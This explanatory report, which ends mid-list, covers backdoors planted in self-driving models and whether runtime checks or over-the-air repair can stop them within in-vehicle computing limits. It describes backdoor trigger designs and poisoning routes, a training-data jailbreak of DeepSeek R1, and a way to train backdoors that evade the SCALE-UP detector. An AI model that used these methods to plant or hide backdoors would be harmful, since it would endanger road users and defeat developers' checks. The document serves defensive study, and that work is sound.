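# Defending self-driving software after release: computing limits inside the vehicle and the speed of over-the-air repair

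## What is a backdoor in driving software, and where can it be stopped?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers write part of that software by hand and train the rest. In training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network's output matches the examples in many hours of recorded driving. Nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do in a new scene, so someone who tampers with the recordings or the weights can leave a behaviour in the model that its developer doesn't know about. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

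Once the vehicles are on the road, a manufacturer can either run a check on each vehicle's computer to catch bad behaviour as it happens, or build a clean model and install it in every vehicle. The check needs computing time that a moving car may not have. Replacing the model takes days or months, during which the vehicles keep running the old one.

### From sensors to steering

*BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, describes the traditional design as three stages: perception, prediction and planning, and control. Perception turns the raw signals from cameras, radar, GPS and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a description of the scene, such as where the lane runs, which objects are vehicles and how fast the car is moving. Prediction and planning estimate what other road users will do and choose a path. Control converts that path into throttle, brake and steering commands, often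 with a very simple formula. For example, a PID controller corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, so three numbers define it completely.

The newer design replaces most of these stages with a single network that turns sensor data into a driving path or directly into commands. One variety, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and text, may write out its reasoning, and outputs a path. In some hybrid designs, a "world model" predicts the next few frames of video and passes its internal representation of the future to a smaller network that picks the path.

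A defender can check a modular system in more places than a single network, because the modular system produces more intermediate results, such as a list of detected objects, that another program can compare with radar data.

### Backdoors, adversarial inputs and bugs

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model, during training or by altering its weights, and that stays hidden until a trigger (a pattern, object or situation) switches it on. Let F be the clean model, F′ the tampered one and x the input. The two models drive alike, with F′(x) ≈ F(x), unless x contains the trigger, in which case F′(x) moves to whatever the attacker chose. Backdoors are hard to find because a developer who tests on ordinary driving is testing inputs on which the two models agree.

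An attacker can fool a network without tampering with it by working out an adversarial input, such as a printed pattern that makes a detector overlook a stop sign. That usually requires detailed knowledge of the network, and the pattern tends to look odd. A backdoor requires tampering with the model, and the access needed is hard to get, but the trigger can then be an ordinary object such as a traffic cone. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues examined 21 studies of attacks that made a whole vehicle fail, and only three involved tampering with training data. They regard that kind of access as hard to achieve in practice, which is a fair reason to consider backdoors less likely than adversarial inputs, though not less serious.

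An ordinary bug differs from both because nobody intended it or chose the conditions that set it off, and enough testing or driving will tend to expose it. Someone planting a backdoor, however, can choose a trigger that the developer's tests are unlikely to contain. The distinction makes no practical difference to the people in the car, and the manufacturer repairs a bug and a backdoor in much the same way.

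### Who could plant one

Data suppliers are the most obvious candidates. Developers buy in a lot of labelling, and Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that the makers of well-known public driving datasets credit outside firms such as Scale AI for their labels. Their attacker is a dishonest annotator who can edit the dataset but knows nothing about how the developer will train on it. Burbano and colleagues add a variant in which an intruder compromises the data loggers in a company's own test cars, so the attack needs no dishonest supplier.

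A model supplier can plant a backdoor more directly. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) note in *BadDreamer* that driving world models often start from open-source checkpoints (published sets of weights) or pass through third-party pipelines. A backdoor in the starting weights may survive the developer's further training.

An employee with access to the training data or the weights can also plant a backdoor without going through the supply chain. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list insiders, nation-states and terrorist groups as the likely sources of backdoors in general-purpose AI models.

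The last way to insert a backdoor is through an over-the-air update, which is software or a new set of weights that a manufacturer sends to a vehicle wirelessly and installs without a workshop visit. Anyone who could forge an update could put a backdoor into vehicles that left the factory without one. They would not need to retrain the model, since small changes to existing weights can be enough. Manufacturers can't simply close the update channel, because it is also the quickest way to deliver a fix.

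### What researchers have demonstrated

Lane detection is the part of perception that finds the edges of the lane. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, planted backdoors in four detectors, with a patch of mud or a traffic cone as the trigger. When the trigger was in view, the detectors missed the lane markings, shifted them sideways or rotated them. The attacks' average success rate was about 67% to 77% on a dataset of busy city scenes and 81% to 95% on one of highway scenes. On 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, it fell to 57%. These percentages count lanes and lane points in still images, not errors in a moving car's steering. A wrong output from one model does not always make the vehicle move wrongly. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks fooled the model but failed to disturb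 the car, largely because their designs ignored physical limits such as how fast a car can turn its wheels.

Burbano and colleagues tested a backdoor in closed loop, placing it in the low-level controller, the least likely part of the system. The trigger was a car ahead of the victim that sped up and slowed down in a fixed rhythm, which made the victim's adaptive cruise control (the function that holds a gap to the vehicle in front) overreact. In simulation, the victim crashed every time when the attacker accelerated hard. With gentler driving, it crashed in 33% of runs under a PID controller and 78% under an LQR controller, both standard types. The same manoeuvre never caused a crash with a clean controller. In a lane-keeping version, marks on the road made the vehicle cross the line by up to 62% of its width. The cruise-control attack also worked on small laboratory robots, in half the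 attempts with the mildest manoeuvre and in all of them with stronger ones.

The movements of other cars can also trigger a backdoor. Chen and colleagues trained driving agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and planted a backdoor triggered when two nearby vehicles overtook or braked in a particular combination. The main agent then swerved left and failed between 56% and 100% of its missions, depending on the road and the manoeuvre. However, an agent without the backdoor also failed about a fifth of its missions on the harder maps. The agent also received a summary of its surroundings from the simulator, so no real camera or lidar had to recognise the trigger.

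The evidence for backdoor attacks on language-based driving models is weaker than the reported success rates suggest. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports average success of 87% and 90% on two sizes of a model that answers questions about driving scenes. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a prompt in a different language. Graffiti alone succeeded 30% of the time on the smaller model and 12% on the larger, while the change of language alone reached 85% and 95%. The attack therefore depended mainly on the prompt, which someone who can only paint graffiti does not control. Both models were also small and far from production driving software.

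The world-model attack by Shuai and colleagues is the more worrying one for newer designs. Their trigger was an approaching delivery rider in yellow, edited into recorded video. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the world model predicted an empty road where the rider should have been, and the planning network, which the attack had not altered, planned to keep going. Both failures occurred together in 86% of triggered cases.

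A routine acceptance test would have raised little alarm in any of these experiments. The accuracy of one of the lane detectors on clean images fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%. The smaller language model scored slightly better on several measures of answer quality after the attack than before. Burbano and colleagues even ran a dedicated crash-finding tool 30 times on each of their backdoored controllers, and it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR.

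### No known case in a vehicle in service

All of this comes from laboratories, and no backdoored driving model has so far been found in a vehicle on public roads. The nearest automotive case involves conventional malware rather than a planted behaviour in a driving model. *First Malware Built Specifically for Car Head Units Fuels Botnet* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on malicious software for head units, the dashboard computers that run navigation and entertainment. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky linked this software to a network of millions of hijacked devices.

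There is at least one known case outside the car industry. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and gave users a way past its safety rules. The researcher did this alone in 2025, without access to the developer.

The absence of known backdoor attacks on the roads is somewhat reassuring, since the access an attacker needs is hard to get and criminals have easier ways to make money from a car. But to a crash investigator, a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary misjudgment by the network. Evidence about detection therefore has to come from experiments, and evidence about repair from ordinary software faults, which manufacturers have fixed across whole fleets many times.

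### Four places to stop it

A defence can act on the training data, the finished model or the running vehicle, or it can repair the fleet. Burbano and colleagues sort existing defences into groups that match the first three. Fleet repair is a separate category because every vehicle carries its own copy of the model, so a carmaker has to update each car, while a chatbot operator can replace a bad model in its own data centre.

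The earliest defences work on the training data, and if they succeed, no later defence is needed. The developer can check where each recording came from, screen for doctored samples, or train in a way that limits the influence of any one of them. Results so far are mixed. Three image-forensics detectors each caught fewer than 3% of the doctored road images made by Liao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tried smoothing the recorded trajectories before training. For the simplest of their triggers, this cut mission failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted behaviour was sudden braking, but did nothing when it was a swerve. Burbano and colleagues have the strongest result, a design method for LQR controllers that provably caps how strongly the controller can amplify any disturbance, provided that the attacker's changes to the data stay below a set size. The proof depends on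 the controller being a simple linear formula, so it does not carry over to a large neural network.

Once a model is finished, developers can use offline defence, which means searching for a backdoor or trying to remove it on their own computers. Time and processing power are comparatively plentiful there, but the defence can still fail. When Liao and colleagues retrained a backdoored lane detector on clean images for 50 rounds, the attack's success rate only dropped from 74% to 64%. Some backdoors are designed to be even harder to find. VillainNet, for example, works in only one of the many sub-networks a model can switch between.

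A runtime defence checks or corrects the model while the vehicle is driving. It is the only one of the four that can help when a trigger appears, but it must share the vehicle's fixed computing capacity with the driving software. An attacker may also target that capacity with a backdoor that slows the model down instead of misdirecting it.

Once somebody finds the problem, the manufacturer can begin repairing the fleet. It must build a clean model, test it, get any approval the law requires, and install it in vehicles in different countries, some of them parked in garages with no signal.

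These last two defences work on very different timescales. A camera that delivers ten frames a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, and at 72 km/h the car travels two metres in that time. A warning that arrives several frames late may come after the swerve. A fleet repair, by contrast, takes days or months.

A rough count shows how the two combine. Suppose a fleet has N vehicles, each vehicle meets the trigger λ times a day on average, the average vehicle waits T days for its repair, and the runtime defence misses a share m of the encounters. The expected number of times the backdoor takes effect before the repair is then

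E = N × λ × T × m

In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles each meet the trigger once in 1,000 days and wait 30 days for a repair. With no runtime defence (m = 1), the backdoor takes effect 300 times. A runtime defence that catches half of the encounters cuts this to 150, and so does a repair that arrives in 15 days. An attacker who deliberately places triggers on the road can raise the encounter rate λ far above chance, so that any increase in the missed share or the waiting time adds more activations.

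## How much time and computing power does a vehicle have to spare?

The time available for a runtime defence depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the distance to the hazard. The driving software uses much of that time before any check begins.

### What a delay costs in metres

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, worked out the time limit for small electric shuttles that their company, PerceptIn, ran in the US, Japan, China and Switzerland. Four things happen between the moment a sensor picks up an obstacle and the moment the shuttle stands still. The computer works out a command (T_comp), the shuttle's internal network carries it to the brakes (T_data), the brakes begin to grip (T_mech), and the shuttle slows to a stop. During the first three it keeps its speed v. Braking with a constant deceleration a then takes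 v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which covers v²/(2a) metres. If the obstacle is D metres away when the sensor picks it up, the shuttle stops in time only if

(T_comp + T_data + T_mech) × v + v²/(2a) ≤ D

The shuttles typically travel at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) and brake at 4 m/s². The network adds a delay of about 1 ms and the brakes about 19 ms. Braking takes 3.9 metres regardless of computing speed. The mean computing latency of 164 ms adds about a metre, so the shuttle can stop for anything at least 5 metres away. In the worst case, computing took 740 ms, which increased that distance to about 8.3 metres.

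The same formula gives the time left for a check. With an obstacle 6 metres away, the computer must produce its command within 351 ms, so a computer that needs 164 ms has 187 ms to spare. At 5 metres, it has 9 ms to spare.

Each extra delay costs distance in proportion to speed:

| Extra delay | Shuttle, 20 km/h | City street, 50 km/h | Motorway, 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m |
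| 100 ms | 0.6 m | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 1.4 s | 7.8 m | 19 m | 47 m |

An extra 3.3 metres can matter on a motorway, even though braking from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² already takes 139 metres. Suppose an obstacle stands exactly where the car would otherwise have stopped. If the car travels Δ metres further before braking with deceleration a, it hits the obstacle at √(2aΔ). An extra 20 ms then means an impact at 8 km/h, 100 ms means 19 km/h, and 1.4 seconds means 70 km/h.

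The formula covers obstacles ahead. If a backdoor steers the car sideways, the time limit is roughly the room left in the lane divided by the sideways speed. A car with half a metre of room that drifts at 1 m/s leaves its lane in half a second.

A check adds to T_comp only if the vehicle waits for the result. It can instead run alongside the driving model and raise an alarm if needed, but then the vehicle acts on unchecked output until the check finishes. If both run on the same processor, the check may also slow the driving model.

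Yu and colleagues also gave their shuttles a way to brake without the main computer. Radar and sonar trigger the brakes directly, so the shuttle can stop for objects 4.1 metres away, close to the physical minimum. A backdoor in the driving model can't block this. It is a good safeguard against a model that keeps driving towards an obstacle, at least at the low speeds of a shuttle, but a poor one against a model that swerves into an empty oncoming lane.

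Developers often aim for 100 ms from sensor input to driving decision. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, justified this target on the grounds that the fastest human reactions take 100 to 150 ms and a machine should be quicker. They also noted that it matched standards published by Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and the design specifications of a self-driving car built by the online school Udacity. The target is not based on law or crash statistics. A shuttle can take longer than 100 ms to decide and still avoid an obstacle 6 metres away, while a fast car cannot avoid a pedestrian who steps out close in front of it even if it decides instantly.

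### Why the worst case matters more than the mean

A vehicle has to meet its time limit in every cycle. At ten commands a second, the rate Yu and colleagues chose, it runs 36,000 cycles an hour. If one cycle in 10,000 runs late, each vehicle has three or four late cycles an hour, and these barely change the mean latency.

A steady rate of commands doesn't mean that each one is on time, either. The shuttles' computer starts on a new frame before it finishes the previous one, so it can issue a command every 100 ms even though each takes 164 ms to produce.

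Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *SlackDrive* that a mean can be badly misleading. They tested a driving model that needs 226 ms per plan on an otherwise idle processor, and they varied the processor's load as other software in a car would. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and late plans counted as zero. With a limit of 250 ms, which the model should have met comfortably, it scored 21 because most of its plans arrived too late. It scored about 88 with no time limit.

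To guarantee a response time, an engineer has to add the slowest run of the defensive check to the slowest run of the driving model, even if the two rarely coincide. In the shuttles, the driving software's worst case was 576 ms longer than its mean, a gap several times the mean itself, so making that software's timing more predictable would help more than trimming a few milliseconds off the check.

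### What a second computer costs

A manufacturer could install another computer and run the checks there. That costs power. Yu and colleagues estimate the loss with a simple formula in which E is the energy in the battery, P_V the power that the vehicle uses to move, and P_AD the power that the driving computer and sensors use:

hours lost = E/P_V − E/(P_V + P_AD)

Yu and colleagues' shuttle has a 6 kWh battery and uses 0.6 kW to move, so it could run for 10 hours without self-driving equipment. The equipment uses 0.175 kW, which cuts the running time to 7.7 hours. An idle second server uses another 31 W and shortens the running time by a further 0.3 hours, which they estimate loses 3% of a day's revenue for a vehicle that works ten hours a day.

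At full load, the second server uses 149 W and cuts the shuttle's running time from 7.7 hours to 6.5, a loss of about 1.25 hours. The paper attributes a loss of about 3.5 hours to this server, but that figure is the total loss compared with a shuttle that has no driving computer, and it includes 2.3 hours lost before the server is added.

The share is large because the shuttle needs so little power to move. In a car that used, for example, 15 kW at speed, 149 W would shorten the range by about 1%. Energy use is therefore a weak argument against a second computer in an ordinary car. Heat and price may be stronger arguments. Yu and colleagues needed only ordinary fans because all their computing used less than 200 W, but NVIDIA rates the developer kit for its current vehicle computer at 350 W.

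Doing the work on a remote server would avoid the extra hardware, but the connection is too slow for full camera data. Each PerceptIn shuttle recorded up to a terabyte a day even after compression, which staff copied off by hand in the evening. Sending that much data over a ten-hour day would require about 220 megabits a second per vehicle. The shuttles' only live transmission was an hourly log of a few kilobytes. A remote server could check small samples, but this defence would stop working whenever the vehicle lost its signal.

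### Why a chip's advertised speed misleads

Chip makers advertise operations per second, the number of multiplications and additions a chip's arithmetic units can perform each second. To run a neural network, the chip also has to fetch weights and intermediate results from memory, and in a vehicle this often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, give a formula for estimating latency from both. A network runs as a sequence of blocks. Within each block the chip fetches data and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the time for that block:

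latency ≈ sum over blocks of max(operations / compute rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move to or from memory per second. The formula assumes perfect software, so it gives a minimum time. When Jiang and colleagues compared it with carefully tuned code on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card (GPU), the code reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

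*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (Huang and Gao, 2026) applies the formula to a model with about 4 billion weights that steers a simulated Moon rover. A car's model of similar size and inputs would face the same limits. The minimum latency is 108 ms on a desktop RTX 5090 and 340 ms on AGX Thor, an NVIDIA chip for robots and other machines. Thor has the higher compute rate, at 250 trillion operations a second against 210 trillion, both with 16-bit numbers, but its memory moves only 273 gigabytes a second, against 1,792 for the desktop card.

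These figures imply that one forward pass takes roughly 23 trillion operations and moves about 93 gigabytes. Thor could finish the arithmetic in 91 ms but needs 340 ms to move the data, so doubling its arithmetic units would not make the pass faster. Huang and Gao didn't time the model on Thor, and real code would be slower than this 340 ms minimum. At the efficiency Jiang and colleagues measured, a pass would take between 410 and 460 ms.

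The same weakness appears when a manufacturer replaces one chip generation with the next. NVIDIA lists 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the vehicle version of Thor, nearly four times the 254 trillion of its predecessor, Orin. Memory bandwidth rose by only a third, from 205 to 273 gigabytes a second. A model limited by memory bandwidth would therefore run only about a third faster on the new chip.

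Advertised figures can be larger still. NVIDIA's *Back to School*, a buying guide for students, gives the robotics version of Thor 2,070 trillion operations a second, eight times the figure that Huang and Gao used. The higher figure is for operations on 4-bit numbers, which are much less demanding, and on sparse networks, in which the chip can skip weights that are zero. Using 4-bit numbers does help in practice, because a 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. However, a developer has to test whether the model still drives as well with less precise weights, and would have to repeat that test for a defence.

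### The computers in today's vehicles

Tesla designs its own chips. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* puts the second generation (HW4, or AI4) at about 122 trillion operations a second and 224 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per chip. The table compares it with NVIDIA's chips and the desktop card, and gives the shortest time each would need to read a model of one billion 16-bit weights (2 gigabytes) from memory once.

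| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, second generation | 122 | 224 | 8.9 ms |
| NVIDIA Orin | 254 (8-bit) | 205 | 9.8 ms |
| NVIDIA Thor | 1,000 (8-bit) | 273 | 7.3 ms |
| RTX 5090 desktop card | 210 (16-bit) | 1,792 | 1.1 ms |

The three vehicle chips have nearly the same values in the last column, although their advertised operations differ by a factor of eight. Actual latency is longer than that column suggests, because a network moves its intermediate results as well as its weights. The rover model's weights, for example, fill about 8 gigabytes, and each forward pass moves more than ten times that much data.

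Tesla's next chip, AI5, should ease the memory limit, though by less than its publicity implies. Elon Musk told investors it would be 40 times better than AI4 "by some metrics" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*). *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reports eight to ten times AI4's raw compute and about five times its memory bandwidth. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* reports five times the useful compute of two AI4 chips and warns readers not to expect better self-driving from it soon. Notebookcheck reports that volume production won't start until 2027.

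Most cars on the road keep the computer they were built with. By SemiAnalysis' figures, Tesla's first-generation chip had less than a third of the bandwidth of the second, which would put it at about 68 gigabytes a second and 29 ms in the last column of the table. A check that takes 9 ms on one car could therefore take 29 ms on an older one, which also has less computing power to spare. To protect the whole fleet, a manufacturer must either design the check for the weakest computer or build and test a separate version for each generation.

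### How full the budget is in 2026

Large driving models can take more than the whole 100 ms. Alpamayo 1.5 is an open vision-language-action model with 10 billion weights. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed it at 717 ms per frame on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. At 120 km/h a car covers 24 metres in that time. Generating about 16 words or word fragments of reasoning, one at a time, took 272 ms, the largest share of the total.

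Li and colleagues cut the total to 151 ms with several shortcuts:

- Three of the four video frames in each window also appeared in the previous one, so the program processes only the new frame and keeps its earlier results for the rest.
- A small helper network guesses several words of the reasoning at once, and the main model checks the guesses together.
- The part that draws the driving path normally refines it in eight steps. The program calculates four of them and fills in the others from saved results.
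- The main model's weights shrink to 4 bits.

The model drove about as accurately as before, and in simulation it collided slightly less often. But its time of 151 ms still misses the 100 ms target, even on a GPU that no production car carries. NVIDIA's datasheet for another Thor kit lists a version of that GPU with 1,792 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 6.6 times Thor's. Even if only a third of the 151 ms depended on memory speed and the rest took no longer on Thor, the total on Thor would be about 430 ms.

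A smaller model can meet the target in a real car. In *AUGUstus*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese carmaker XPeng to build one on a language model with 2 billion weights. It took 74 ms on an H800, a data-centre GPU, and 83 ms in a vehicle during preliminary tests in Guangzhou. That leaves 17 ms of a 100 ms budget for everything else. They report no other in-vehicle figure and no worst case.

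The XPeng model is that fast because it doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts. When Ye and colleagues had it do so, it took 4.6 seconds on the H800, about 4.5 seconds longer. A car on a motorway travels 150 metres in that time. Writing out the reasoning didn't improve the driving score, which was 90.6 out of 100 either way. Training the model on written explanations did help, as it scored 89.2 without that training.

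Written reasoning is useful for defence because it is one of the few things in a single-network design that another program could check. The XPeng car's model normally doesn't write any. It can explain a path afterwards if asked, but by design the path can't depend on that explanation, so a harmless-sounding one would be weak evidence that the path is safe.

Latency figures from different papers are hard to compare. For the driving model ORION, *Commit2Drive* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 1,106 ms on a data-centre GPU and reports its own measurement of 251 ms on an RTX 4090. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives 521 ms for the same model. The gap between models also varies. ORION took twice as long as its rival MindDrive on the data-centre GPU, but the two were within 5 ms of each other on the RTX 4090. A claim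 that a defence "adds 10%" therefore means little without knowing the model, chip and software.

### Whether the vehicle can free up time

The case for more optimism is that driving software wastes a good deal of its budget. An engineer who sets a model's workload for the busiest moment leaves the processor partly idle the rest of the time, and Pei and colleagues built a scheduler to use that idle time. Their driving model can run at three settings, which take 54, 84 and 226 ms on an idle processor and differ in how much of the camera image the model keeps. After each cycle the scheduler divides the actual latency by the expected one. It tracks the recent average μ of this ratio and its recent spread σ, and before the next cycle it picks the best-driving setting for which

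expected latency × (μ + κσ) ≤ time limit

where κ is a safety margin that the engineer chooses. In an invented example, suppose that recent cycles ran 50% slow (μ = 1.5) with a spread of 0.1, and that κ is 2. The scheduler multiplies each expected latency by 1.7, which gives 92, 143 and 384 ms. With a limit of 180 ms it picks the middle setting.

In tests with a 180 ms limit, the scheduler scored 83.3, compared with 81.1 for the best fixed setting. With a 250 ms limit, the scheduler scored 85.9 and the best fixed setting still scored 81.1. The scheduler missed the limit in fewer than 1% of cycles when the limit was 130 ms or more. It failed when the load jumped at random, because past latency then can't be used to predict the next cycle. This is a serious weakness for a defence that relies on the freed time, particularly if an attacker can influence the load.

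Running different parts of a model at different rates frees more time. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits its model into a large part that interprets the scene in 80 ms and a smaller part that plans the path in 37 ms. Running both takes 117 ms per cycle, but the planner can reuse an earlier interpretation, which cuts the cycle to 37 ms. With interpretations one second old, the average error of the planned path on recorded drives rose by only 0.62%, from 0.322 to 0.324 metres.

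The saving is smaller than it looks, because Huang and colleagues count the large part's running time as zero in cycles that reuse its results, but it still has to run now and then. If it ran once a second on the same processor, it would take up 8% of the processor's time, so the saving would still be large. Reuse also creates a security risk. If the large part processes a trigger, the effect could persist in the planner until the next refresh, even after the trigger has left the camera's view. With one refresh a second, a car at 120 km/h could travel up to 33 metres in that time.

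A vehicle can also save computation by following a planned path for longer before it plans again. Huang and Gao's rover chose how far to go based on how much clear ground was ahead. It needed about half as many forward passes as a rover that replanned every 2 metres, and both reached their goal in 90% of runs. But the rover moves at no more than 0.8 m/s among obstacles that mostly stand still, so a car in traffic could save much less.

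There is spare time, at least on average, but it's less clear that a developer would use it for a defence. Pei and colleagues used the spare time they found to improve driving, and Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used theirs to make the model respond faster. NVIDIA markets Thor for larger driving models, conversational assistants, and monitoring the driver and passengers, all of which would compete with a security check for memory bandwidth.

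The developers have a reasonable argument against slow checks. Pei and colleagues compared their 84 ms and 226 ms settings in 10,439 recorded scenes. Only the faster setting caused a collision in 352 scenes, and only the slower one did in 26. Moving to the faster setting to make room for a 142 ms check would cause a net 326 extra collisions, equal to about 3% of scenes. Even a check that caught every trigger would do more harm than good unless triggers appeared in more than about 3% of scenes. These are benchmark scenes and not a sample of ordinary driving, so the real threshold is probably different. An attacker could also make triggers more frequent in one area by placing them there. The comparison still favours fast checks. One that takes 5 or 10 ms might fit into the time that a well-designed scheduler leaves free, without moving the driving model to a worse setting.

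## Which backdoor defences can run inside a vehicle?

Whether a defence fits into a few spare milliseconds depends largely on how many extra forward passes it needs. A forward pass is one run of a network, here the driving network, from input to output. If each pass takes t milliseconds, a defence that adds c passes adds about c × t milliseconds to each frame, or less if the chip has idle capacity and can process several inputs together. In the XPeng car, the spare 17 ms would be enough for about a fifth of another pass.

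Researchers developed most runtime backdoor defences for image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, such as "stop sign". These classifiers are tiny compared with a driving model, so the defences' published timings are faster than a carmaker could expect.

### Running the model again on altered copies

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that works because an ordinary trigger overrides everything else in the picture. The detector blends the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images, and the network classifies every blend. Blending obscures a harmless image, so the network's answers become uncertain, but if the image contains a trigger, the network keeps giving the attacker's label with near certainty.

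The program measures this uncertainty as entropy, averaged over the N blends:

H = (1/N) × Σₙ Hₙ, where Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i for blend n. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when two labels have half each. The program flags the image if H falls below a threshold. A defender can set that threshold without seeing the trigger, by measuring H on clean images and picking the value that 1% of them fall below. This sets the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags, at 1%. At that setting, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits that carried a small square.

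Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, so STRIP has to compute ten extra passes. On a Tesla K80, an old data-centre GPU, the extra passes took 6.1 ms, only 1.3 times the 4.6 ms for the original image, because the GPU processed many small images at once.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects triggered images by brightening them. In a backdoored network, harmless images tend to change label as they brighten, while triggered ones tend to keep it. The program multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped at the maximum, to make five copies of the image. It then calculates the fraction of copies that keep the original label and flags the image if that fraction is above a chosen threshold. The copies require five extra passes through the network, but classification took only about 5% longer.

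Guo and colleagues compared detectors by the chance that each would rate a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On small photographs, SCALE-UP averaged 0.93 over six attacks and STRIP averaged 0.76. STRIP did no better than guessing against two newer attacks that alter the whole picture slightly instead of adding a patch. An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the backdoor to switch off in brightened copies of an image, which cut SCALE-UP's score to 0.47. However, a little random noise in the image was often enough to stop that backdoor.

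The low running times would not apply to a large driving model, which leaves far less of the chip idle. On NVIDIA's Thor, the rover model that Huang and Gao analysed needs about 91 ms of arithmetic per pass, so ten blends would take at least 0.9 seconds however well the chip batched them. A vehicle could therefore check only some of its frames. If the XPeng car used all its spare time for STRIP, it could complete the ten extra passes once every 49 frames, or about every five seconds. At 120 km/h it would travel 163 metres between checks, far enough to encounter and pass a trigger.

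STRIP also has a problem in principle, because a driving model outputs a path rather than a label. A developer could measure how much the path varies between blends, but a steady path would be normal on a straight, empty road, where the right path is straight ahead whatever the second picture shows. Gao and colleagues also accept that STRIP can miss a trigger that works only on certain kinds of object, and traffic offers many such conditions. If the trigger were a manoeuvre by two nearby cars, as in the attack by Chen and colleagues, blending in another road scene would probably destroy it, and the model would behave normally on every blend.

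### Cleaning the picture first

A defender can also try to destroy the trigger in the image before the network receives it. The best-known method is zero-shot image purification (ZIP). According to *BDFirewall* (2025), ZIP first turns the image grey and blurs it, which damages the trigger along with everything else. It then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

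ZIP restores images very slowly. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) reports times of 1.4 to 1.6 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A simpler method that runs the same classifiers only once took 3 to 5 ms in total, so ZIP takes as long as roughly 300 to 500 passes. The multiple would be lower for a slower driving model, since the diffusion model takes equally long whichever network it protects. But a car on a motorway would still travel at least 47 metres before the restored image was ready.

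ZIP is not especially reliable either. Over 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset, it restored the correct label of a triggered image 39% of the time on average. *BDFirewall* attributes this to ZIP applying the same blur to every trigger, whatever its size or strength. In tests on models that handle both images and text, *BadToken* (2025) found that the restoration could bring back the features that set off the backdoor, particularly when the trigger was a patch. A diffusion model can also change the rest of the picture, as *SemPurify* (2026) points out. In a driving scene, the altered detail could be a distant pedestrian. *SemPurify* proposes guiding the restoration with a description of the image's content, which may protect that content but requires more computation.

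The simpler method, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image a little and fills the margin, so that the trigger changes size and position. In the same 21 tests, it restored the correct label 52% of the time on average, which is better than ZIP, and it ran hundreds of times faster. However, its results ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect.

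### Correcting the network from inside

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Ahlers and colleagues found that a trigger often shifts these numbers by about the same amount in the same direction, whatever else is in the picture. Their defence, FIRE, estimates this shift and subtracts it while the network is running, without changing the network's weights.

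The estimate is simple if the defender has pairs of images, with and without the trigger. Let h(x) be the activations that image x produces at a chosen layer. The shift b is the average over all pairs of

h(image with trigger) − h(same image without it)

and the network continues from h(x) − b instead of h(x). Ahlers and colleagues tried this with 100 pairs on seven attacks, each against three combinations of network and dataset (two networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, and one on traffic signs). In 10 of the 21 configurations, the corrected network read triggered images within one percentage point of its normal accuracy. The largest gap was 13 points. These are results for the best layer in each case, and the best layer depended on the attack.

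Nobody in a moving car has such pairs, so the version for live use works from suspicious images as they arrive. It averages two differences:

- the mean activations of the suspicious images minus those of 100 clean images
- the mean activations of the suspicious images minus those of blurred and recoloured copies of them, since blurring tends to damage a trigger more than real objects

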